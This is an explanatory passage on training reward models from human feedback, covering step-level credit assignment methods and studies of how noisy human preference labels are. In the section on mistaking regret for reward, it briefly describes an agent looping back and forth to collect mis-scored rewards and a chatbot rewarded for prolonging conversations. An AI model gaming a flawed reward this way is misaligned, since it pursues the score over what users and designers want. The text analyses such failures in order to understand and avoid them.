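Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a second source of information to the comparisons. They cite psychological research suggesting that people who evaluate behaviour attend only to the parts they need. They then assume that these are the parts that best predict what happens next. The method works as follows:

1. Train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. This network is a transformer, so it has attention weights, which set how much each earlier step contributes to a prediction.
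2. For each clip, average these weights over the network's layers to get each step's share of the attention, $\alpha_t$.
3. Multiply the reward model's current total for the clip, $\hat G$, by each share to get a target for that step.
4. Add the squared distance from these targets to the comparison loss, with a weight $\lambda$.

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2$$

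Here $T$ is the number of steps. If the shares for gripping, lifting and placing are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the targets for a total of 5 are 1, 2 and 2. The second model in the table matches them exactly, while the first has a mean squared error of 8. The extra term constrains only the proportions, so a total that is zero or has the wrong sign satisfies it equally well. The agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons hardly mattered.

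The experiments covered six tasks for a simulated robot arm and three simulated locomotion tasks. Scored relative to an agent trained on the true reward, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for four existing methods, and 0.59 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 0.48 to 0.55. It also handled wrong labels better. When 20 percent of the labels in a window-opening task were wrong, it did better than the basic method it builds on did with perfect labels.

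Splitting the total equally among the steps gave about the same results as the basic method, so the attention weights seem to matter. But the experiments can't show that the world model attends to the same moments as people, because the annotators were programs that preferred the clip with the higher sum of true rewards, and every step counted equally in that sum. The gain more likely comes about because steps that predict the future also tend to be important for the task.

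The shares are never negative, so if the arm spills some coffee in an otherwise good clip, the spill may get a large positive target because it strongly affects what follows. Only the comparisons can correct this.

### Learning which moments mattered

The weights can also come from people's choices. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, change the assumption about how people judge a clip. Their model gives each step a score $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$, and predicts choices from the weighted sums:

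$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A} w_t\,\hat r_t - \sum_{t\in B} w_t\,\hat r_t\Big)$$

Preference Transformer scores each step using everything in the clip up to that step, and weights each score using the whole clip. A score based only on the current state would be the same for a robot's first backflip and its second, because the robot is in the same position both times. With 300 human comparisons, Preference Transformer trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip in a single jump, while a reward model without memory failed.

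Kim and colleagues compared clips themselves, 100 to 1,000 pairs per task, and trained agents on the resulting rewards. The table shows average benchmark scores for the mazes and locomotion, and success rates in percent for the robot arm:

| Task group | True reward | No memory | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
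| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Memory alone helped little in the mazes and hurt on the arm tasks. But the model with equal weights also used an older type of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. In the maze clips that Kim and colleagues inspected, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, moments a person would probably notice.

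Once the reward model is trained, though, the agent maximises the plain sum of the scores $\hat r_t$, without these weights. One clip can score higher than another on the weighted sum but lower on the plain sum, so the agent may pursue something slightly different from what the annotators chose.

Kim and colleagues also compared their own choices with those of a program that picked whichever option had the higher sum of true rewards, and the two often differed. In the maze, for instance, the program ignored which way the robot was facing. The reward models without weights did much better with the program's labels than with human ones. Results from simulated annotators, including those for Hindsight PRIOR, may therefore overstate how well a method would work with people.

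### Spreading one score over an answer

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave a chatbot's reward model unchanged and divide its score for a complete answer among the tokens, instead of giving it all to the last one. The reward model is itself a transformer, and its last layer has attention weights that show how much each token contributed to the final calculation. If $R$ is the score of the whole answer and $\alpha_t$ the share of attention on token $t$, the token's reward is

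$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R \;+\; (1-\beta)\,R\,[t\text{ is the last token}]$$

The bracket is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the usual single reward, while $\beta = 1$ spreads the whole score over the tokens in proportion to attention. For example, if an answer about a kettle scores 2 and the token "vinegar" has 30 percent of the attention, that token gets 0.6 when $\beta = 1$. The rewards add up to $R$, so without discounting each complete answer keeps its total and the best policy stays the same. Changing $\beta$ should therefore affect only the speed and stability of learning.

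Chan and colleagues compared this with the usual single reward and with an equal split across tokens. These are the average rewards during training:

| Task | Single reward at the end | Equal split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| One-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the equal split achieved most of the gain, so having a reward at every token mattered more than knowing which tokens deserved it. But in film reviews, the equal split did worse than a single reward. When Chan and colleagues made the reviews longer, training with a single reward often became unstable, while all the methods that spread the reward remained stable. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained chatbot's answers over the ordinary one's in 69 percent of cases.

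Attention has the same sign problem here as in Hindsight PRIOR. If a good answer contains one dangerous sentence that the reward model attends to closely, that sentence gets a large positive reward. *RED* (2024) also turns one overall score into token rewards, and reports consistently better results than a single reward on question answering, summarisation and reducing harmful answers.

Score differences avoid the sign problem. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies simulated robots that receive one numerical reward at the end. The method cuts each trajectory at a random point and trains a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the final reward. A step's credit is the trajectory's score just after that step minus its score just before. If the mug task scores 0 at the start and then 1,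 3 and 5 after the three steps, the credits are 1, 2 and 2. If the score falls after a spill, the spill gets negative credit.

The same calculation works for text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used an existing toxicity detector to reward a language model after each sentence for how much that sentence lowered the text's toxicity. A second model received a single score from the same detector for its whole text. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, the model with sentence rewards reached a toxicity of 0.081 and the other 0.130, down from 0.192 before training. Because both models learned from the same detector, the difference comes from where in the text they received rewards. This method needs a reward model that can judge unfinished text, and one trained only on complete answers may score fragments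 unreliably.

### Asking people about steps and spans

The most direct solution is to ask annotators which steps were good. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) replayed saved stretches of Atari games so that people could mark individual actions and situations as good or bad without time pressure. A "bad" label means only that some other action would have been better, so the loss raises the combined probability of all the others. A group of networks learned to predict the best action, and the agent earned an extra point for choosing it when the networks agreed closely. With these points added to the game's own rewards, the agent averaged about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

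*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to mathematics at OpenAI. Annotators marked each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on such labels is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is correct.

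The labels for each solution stop at its first mistake. This keeps labelling manageable, since checking a solution without an answer key means looking for its first mistake anyway. The reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.26, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60.

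Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model by using each to select the best of many candidate solutions to the same problem. The process model selected correct solutions to 78.2 percent of the test problems, and it outperformed the outcome model whatever the number of candidates. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model selected correct solutions 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model.

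The two models had learned from different solutions, however, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment, training smaller models on identical solutions. The large process model replaced the human annotators. Step labels still did better than outcome labels at every dataset size, partly because an outcome label marks a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

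All these tests used the reward models to select solutions, not to train a policy. Lightman and colleagues also mention earlier work in which step labels and outcome labels led to similar final performance on easier school problems.

Most chatbot answers don't divide into steps that are right or wrong. For long answers to factual questions, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages that contained errors and name the type of error. They trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive phrases, one for false sentences and one for information missing from the whole answer. The policy receives each model's score at the end of the passage it applies to:

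$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\,[\text{passage } j \text{ ends at token } t]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and the usual KL penalty is subtracted at each token. In the researchers' example, someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. A true sentence after it scores 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. A single score for the whole answer would not show that only the first sentence was wrong.

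In both human and automatic evaluations, the policy trained this way made fewer errors of every type than one trained on comparisons. Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators also agreed more often about each type of error than about which answer was better. They rarely marked exactly the same words, though, so the researchers applied the labels to whole phrases and sentences.

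### Step labels without annotators

Labeling individual steps by hand is expensive, so recent work mostly produces the labels automatically. A common method has a language model continue an unfinished solution several times and counts how often it succeeds. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this method for software tests and labels a step as good if the success rate after it is high enough relative to the rate before it. When the researchers checked 450 of these labels, they corrected 46, or about 10 percent. This may understate the error rate, because people who see a label before judging the step themselves may be more inclined to accept it.

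These labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step that leads to a difficult calculation may get a bad label, while a mistake that the model usually fixes may get a good one.

A language model can also judge the steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for a system that searches for documents before it answers. On 50 trajectories, the researchers' own step labels agreed with the model's 84 percent of the time. A separate check against a stronger language model measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this check, but the final result gives less guidance about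 them than about the other kinds of step.

Software can check the steps where formal rules exist. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) translates each step of a logic problem into a separate claim and tests it with an automatic prover. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step judges with programs, for the same reason that developers prefer programs for checking final results.

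### What people compare: return or regret

All the methods that add up step scores assume that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Researchers call this sum the partial return. Knox and colleagues challenged the assumption in 2022. They proposed that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which they call regret. The two models are:

$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A} r_t - \sum_{t\in B} r_t\Big)$$

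$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big), \qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The stars mean that the values assume the best possible policy from then on. Each term is the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against that policy instead of the agent's own average. The best action in a state therefore has a regret of 0, and every other action has a positive regret. If actions have no random effects, the sum simplifies to

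$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares towards a goal, and each move costs 1 point. From five squares away, the best possible return is −5. The first two clips in this table start there, one moving towards the goal and the other away from it:

| Clip | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
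|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 squares away, moves 2 closer | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 squares away, moves 2 further off | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| 10 squares away, moves 2 closer | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |

The return model predicts an even split between the first two clips, while the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people prefer the robot that moves towards the goal. The third clip shows why the starting point matters, because the robot ends further from the goal than in the second clip despite making no wrong moves.

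In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is racing towards a wall, while another narrowly avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The return model ranks the first car higher because its clip ends before the crash.

They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies. Comparisons based on return don't always, partly because they can't reveal a constant added to every step. Such a constant changes the regrets whenever it changes which behaviour is best. Regret also resolves the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble between a prize and −10. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the gamble, even when it loses, if the prize is 11, and prefers the safe action if the prize is 9.

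To find out what people do, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing those who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The average loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the return model typically gave the participants' actual choices a probability of 54 percent, and the regret model 57 percent. Neither model predicts individual choices well. Stronger evidence for the regret model is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to choose the clip in which the van's situation improved more, which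 the return model can't explain.

The regret model also produced better reward functions from small datasets. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, it led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the return model did. With several hundred, both models led to near-optimal behaviour. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the return model. Without that data, the return model did worse than moving at random.

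The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is harder in a complex robot task than in a small grid. It also needs the best possible values for every reward function tried during training. Knox and colleagues approximated these with a set of policies prepared in advance, but that would be difficult for a large neural network. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for what is likely to follow the clip without making all the regret model's assumptions.

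In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers judged the same step differently depending on the dog's past behaviour, which doesn't fit either model. But they were rating one dog over time and may have used its history as a reference point, which people comparing two separate clips don't have.

The dispute matters less for complete trajectories. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. But complete trajectories make credit assignment harder, because each judgement covers more steps.

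### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by return, training still produces step scores that fit their choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that these scores estimate the advantage under the best policy. On the row of squares, the true reward is −1 for every move, but the learned score would be 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away.

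With exact scores, this mistake doesn't change the best policy, whatever the discount factor, and it can even speed up learning. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the agent can't gain by taking a worse action now to get later rewards. In 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, because each score immediately showed whether an action was good.

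But small errors can be harmful because the agent adds up the scores. Suppose training adds 1.5 to every score, which comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal. A move towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Moving back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, so an agent that maximises the sum never finishes. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still goes straight to the goal.

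Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 training runs, and performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the agent was supposed to finish the task. To reduce the problem, they included clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but didn't completely remove the error.

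Subtracting the best action's score in each state would remove it, but only if people judge by regret. If they judge by return, the subtraction can change which policy is best. Since designers rarely know how their annotators judge, Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction.

Their analysis also offers a different interpretation of chatbot training, which usually scores each response separately and ignores the rest of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward. Suppose the chatbot responds to the kettle question by asking whether the kettle is plastic or steel. The question doesn't itself remove any limescale, but an annotator may prefer it because it leads to better advice. If the score is an advantage, it already includes that later benefit, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The training code is the same under both interpretations, but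 the difference would matter if developers added up scores over a whole conversation, because a small positive error in every score would then reward the chatbot for keeping the user talking.

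## How noisy human feedback is

Estimates of how often human feedback is wrong range from about 1 percent to 60 percent. Much of this spread arises because researchers measure different things and call all of them noise. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, write that annotators at Anthropic and NVIDIA agree only 60 to 70 percent of the time and, a few lines later, that 20 to 40 percent of public preference data is corrupted. But two people can disagree without either of them having made a mistake. The published figures cover four quantities:

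| Quantity | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Two people's judgements of the same behaviour | Ana prefers the short kettle answer and Ben the long one |
| Consistency | One person's judgements on two occasions | Ana gives the same answer 80 points on Monday and 40 on Friday |
| Error against a true reward | A person's judgement and a reward function written for the task | Ana prefers the clip in which the arm earns fewer points |
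| Flagged labels | A recorded label and a classifier's prediction | The software expected Ana to choose the other answer |

All four quantities are only indirect evidence about the flip rate.

### Agreement between people

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 63 percent agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators for HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Wu also recruited 50 people online to judge 20 comparisons each, and they chose the same answer as the original annotator 56.1 percent of the time. Both rates are low, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

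An agreement rate has to be converted before it says anything about errors. If both people have the same flip rate $e$ and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 63 percent then implies a flip rate of about 25 percent. If the researchers are always right, every disagreement is an annotator's mistake and the flip rate is 37 percent. But agreement would also be 63 percent if nobody made mistakes and three quarters of people preferred A in every pair, or if a quarter of the pairs were obvious and everyone guessed on the rest.

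Collecting more votes per pair would reveal the last case, because the obvious pairs would get unanimous votes. More votes would not distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, since both produce a steady three-to-one split. To tell those apart, researchers have to ask the same person about the same pair again.

### The same person asked twice

In most preference datasets, nobody rates the same item twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches two existing datasets for cases where the same person rated very similar items. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to fulfil a request.

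The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar two prompts were by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score changes in both datasets.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
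| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret as error rates. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. The other 70 had different answers to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are selected. It rises to 54.9 percent with the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

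The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these pairs, which account for 392 observations, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other. Someone who noticed the difference and scored the prompts 20 points apart therefore counts as inconsistent.

Each of the other three pairs words the same request in two ways, so these pairs provide better evidence. Across them, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 points in one wording and 0 in the other.

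The averages for these three pairs also show two kinds of error. The two wordings of the reactor request averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording biased the group as a whole. For a computer security question, 22 percent of people changed their score by more than 30 points between wordings, but their changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked closely at 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot. They sorted these by likely cause:

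| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Rating mistake | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

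Forty-four cases are a small sample, and the classification required a lot of judgement. The researchers assigned cases partly by their content, so it isn't surprising that every greeting ended up under "no preference". PRISM ratings also come from whole conversations, so some people may have been reacting to what came before the greeting. Because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings, it can't show how common any of these causes is overall.

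### When the least consistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. This would be a serious problem for safety training, but the result depends on a different measure of inconsistency.

That measure groups the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and takes the variance of a person's ratings within a theme. It then divides this by the variance expected from the same number of ratings drawn at random from everything the person rated. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they would in a random selection. The measure does not compare repeated judgements.

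Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out. However, the measure may penalise careful distinctions, because someone who separates mild prompts about children from severe ones gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all at 95. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which makes strict raters look consistent.

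To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and checked whether most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. The test also removes half the annotators, a much larger change than dropping a few unreliable ones.

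More reassuringly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the average ratio was clearly below 1, so most people's ratings had more structure than chance would produce. They also found no separate group of bad annotators, and age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. They say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

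### Answers that express no preference

Some answers may not express a preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later research found that people often form preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. They also react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

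Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens when annotators judge whether an answer is harmful, appropriate or politically neutral. Nobody can tell from a single label whether it reflects a settled view or a guess. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive.

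Ghafouri and colleagues object to the common reply that richer noise models, such as a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator and item, can handle all this. They argue that an empty answer needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models can't deal with errors that lean towards permissive verdicts. They do agree that richer models exist, and that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning.

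For training a reward model, the reply is partly right. If people guess between two greetings because they don't care which they get, Bradley-Terry correctly gives both the same score. However, this takes many votes per pair, and most datasets have only one. Bradley-Terry also fails if people without a preference follow a cue such as length or position on the screen, because their votes look like a real preference. The claim about permissive verdicts is weaker because it rests on the questionable ratio.

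Wu's experiment shows how loosely people hold some of these judgements. After choosing between two chatbot answers, participants had to explain their choice. On four of the 20 trials, they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

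Asking annotators to justify a label is therefore a poor way to check it, but this result doesn't show that 91 percent of the original choices were arbitrary. Participants had to remember an unfamiliar text because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations still matched the answer they had chosen.

Repeating some items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which gives only a rough estimate of consistency. With 20 repeats, the standard error for someone who is consistent 80 percent of the time is 9 percentage points. Repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

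### Human labels against a known reward

In a simulation, researchers can compare people's choices with the reward function that defines the task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, using human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. In the task, a simulated robot hand called Adroit has to turn a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of cases in the pen-human dataset and 55 percent in the pen-cloned dataset.

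Random guessing would contradict the true reward only half the time. If annotators were judging by the true reward, reversing every label would cut the error rate from 60 percent to 40. Carelessness can't explain a rate reliably above half, because it pulls the rate towards 50 percent. Either the excess is due to chance, or the annotators were judging something other than the true reward.

Chance may explain part of it. Kim and colleagues used as few as 100 comparisons per task. With 100 comparisons, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so a rate of 55 percent would be compatible with guessing.

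People may also judge clips by a different standard. The total reward over a short clip is higher when the hand already holds the pen in nearly the right position, but a person may prefer the hand that starts with a badly placed pen and turns it most of the way. This would fit Knox and colleagues' evidence that people judge by regret as well as by the rewards inside a clip.

The policies trained on these labels partly support this explanation. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, which would be surprising if the labels pointed away from the goal. But for this task, their method also partly imitates the recorded behaviour, which may explain some of its success. Another method trained on the same labels scored only 4.5 and 14.4.

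Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that data quality limits their results. They support this with a simulated four-legged robot, whose performance dropped as the share of randomly flipped labels approached 50 percent. The two cases aren't equivalent, though, because flipping half the labels at random removes all information about the task, while human labels that contradict the written reward half the time may still contain plenty of information about what people wanted.

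### Labels that software flags

For chatbot answers, some researchers look for suspicious labels with software instead. Cleanlab, a widely used tool, takes a classifier's predictions for examples it was not trained on and flags labels that conflict with confident predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied it to five datasets while developing SelectiveRM, a training method that leaves out suspect labels:

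| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios, but describe the flagged labels only as potentially noisy. A flag means the classifier disagrees with the label, and either may be wrong. If a classifier can't predict people's preferences at all, it will disagree with about half the labels even if every label is correct. The 47.8 percent for SHP is close to that. For HH-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues' standard reward model, trained on the original labels, predicted only 68 percent of the test labels correctly, so we should expect frequent disagreement there too.

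The format of the data may add to the problem. Pan and colleagues work with labels for single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. If a good answer narrowly loses to a better one and is then labeled "bad", a classifier may flag that label even though the original comparison was right.

Labels can be bad even when the classifier flags few of them. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the classifier learns this preference and doesn't flag it. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that marked the wrong answer as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. A classifier trained on the faulty scores could have learned to reproduce them.

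### How much random noise a reward model tolerates

To see how much noise matters, researchers add errors to a dataset and train a reward model on the result. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with their ordinal model, which learns from seven grades of preference. They replaced a growing share of the grades with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench and on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The second column gives the share of labels that should end up favouring the wrong answer, since a random grade does so three times out of seven:

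| Labels replaced | Expected share pointing the wrong way | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RewardBench accuracy fell by less than nine points when half the labels were randomised. This is limited evidence of robustness, because only about a fifth of the labels then favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers moved grades up or down by one step, accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when every grade was moved. A one-step change can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse the preference. The small fluctuations in these results suggest that differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

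Zhang and colleagues flipped ordinary comparisons and found that the damage depends on the dataset. These are the RewardBench results for a standard reward model, in percent:

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

On RewardBench, the model trained on HH-RLHF lost only two points, while the one trained on Skywork-Reward lost 23. The HH-RLHF model had less room to fall because it was much worse to begin with. It also lost eight points on HH-RLHF's own test pairs, so the two-point drop understates the damage.

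Flipped labels can shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores while barely reducing its accuracy. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with increasing shares of flipped labels. With 10 percent flipped, accuracy fell by less than one point. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily, halving at 16 percent for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. When score gaps are smaller, the KL penalty has more influence relative to the reward, so the policy stays closer to its starting point.

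When half of all comparisons are flipped, the labels contain no information. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard Bradley-Terry model then performs at chance level, while its own method still ranked some answers correctly by using abilities the language model had before reward training. In Wu's experiment, using a model trained on such labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, according to a model trained on the original labels. The faulty model's top score kept rising as it saw more answers, but only because the highest of a larger set of scores tends to be higher.

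### Why real noise does more damage

As with flipped thumbs, uniform random flips at rates below 50 percent narrow a majority without reversing it. If 90 percent would choose A, 20 percent flips reduce this to 74 percent, and 40 percent flips to 58 percent. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ shrinks the majority's distance from an even split by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, so detecting the majority equally well takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. This is why accuracy tends to fall slowly at first and then collapse as the flip rate nears 50 percent.

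These experiments also start from data that contain errors, so their "no noise" results still reflect some wrong labels. If 25 percent of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20 percent of all labels raises the share of wrong labels to 35 percent rather than 45, because some flips correct existing mistakes.

Real errors are also spread unevenly. Suppose 20 percent of all labels are wrong, but all the errors are in the quarter of pairs that compare a table with plain text. In that quarter, 80 percent of the labels are wrong, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong format. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, most labels for every kind of pair would still be correct.

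Errors on close pairs can do little harm if they are random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, under which most errors occur where the two scores are similar and the higher-scoring answer always has more than a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Although 33.6 percent of the labels favoured the lower-scoring answer, the scaling trend found with perfect labels still appeared, slightly less clearly.

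Wu tested a harsher case by reversing the labels of the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller reward model then changed its preference on 40 percent of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random (44 percent). Reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23 percent. Annotators who guess would mislabel about half of the close pairs, so reversing every close pair is an extreme test. It is more realistic if annotators decide close pairs by a shared habit, such as picking the longer answer, because they would then make the same mistakes.

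## Training when some labels are wrong

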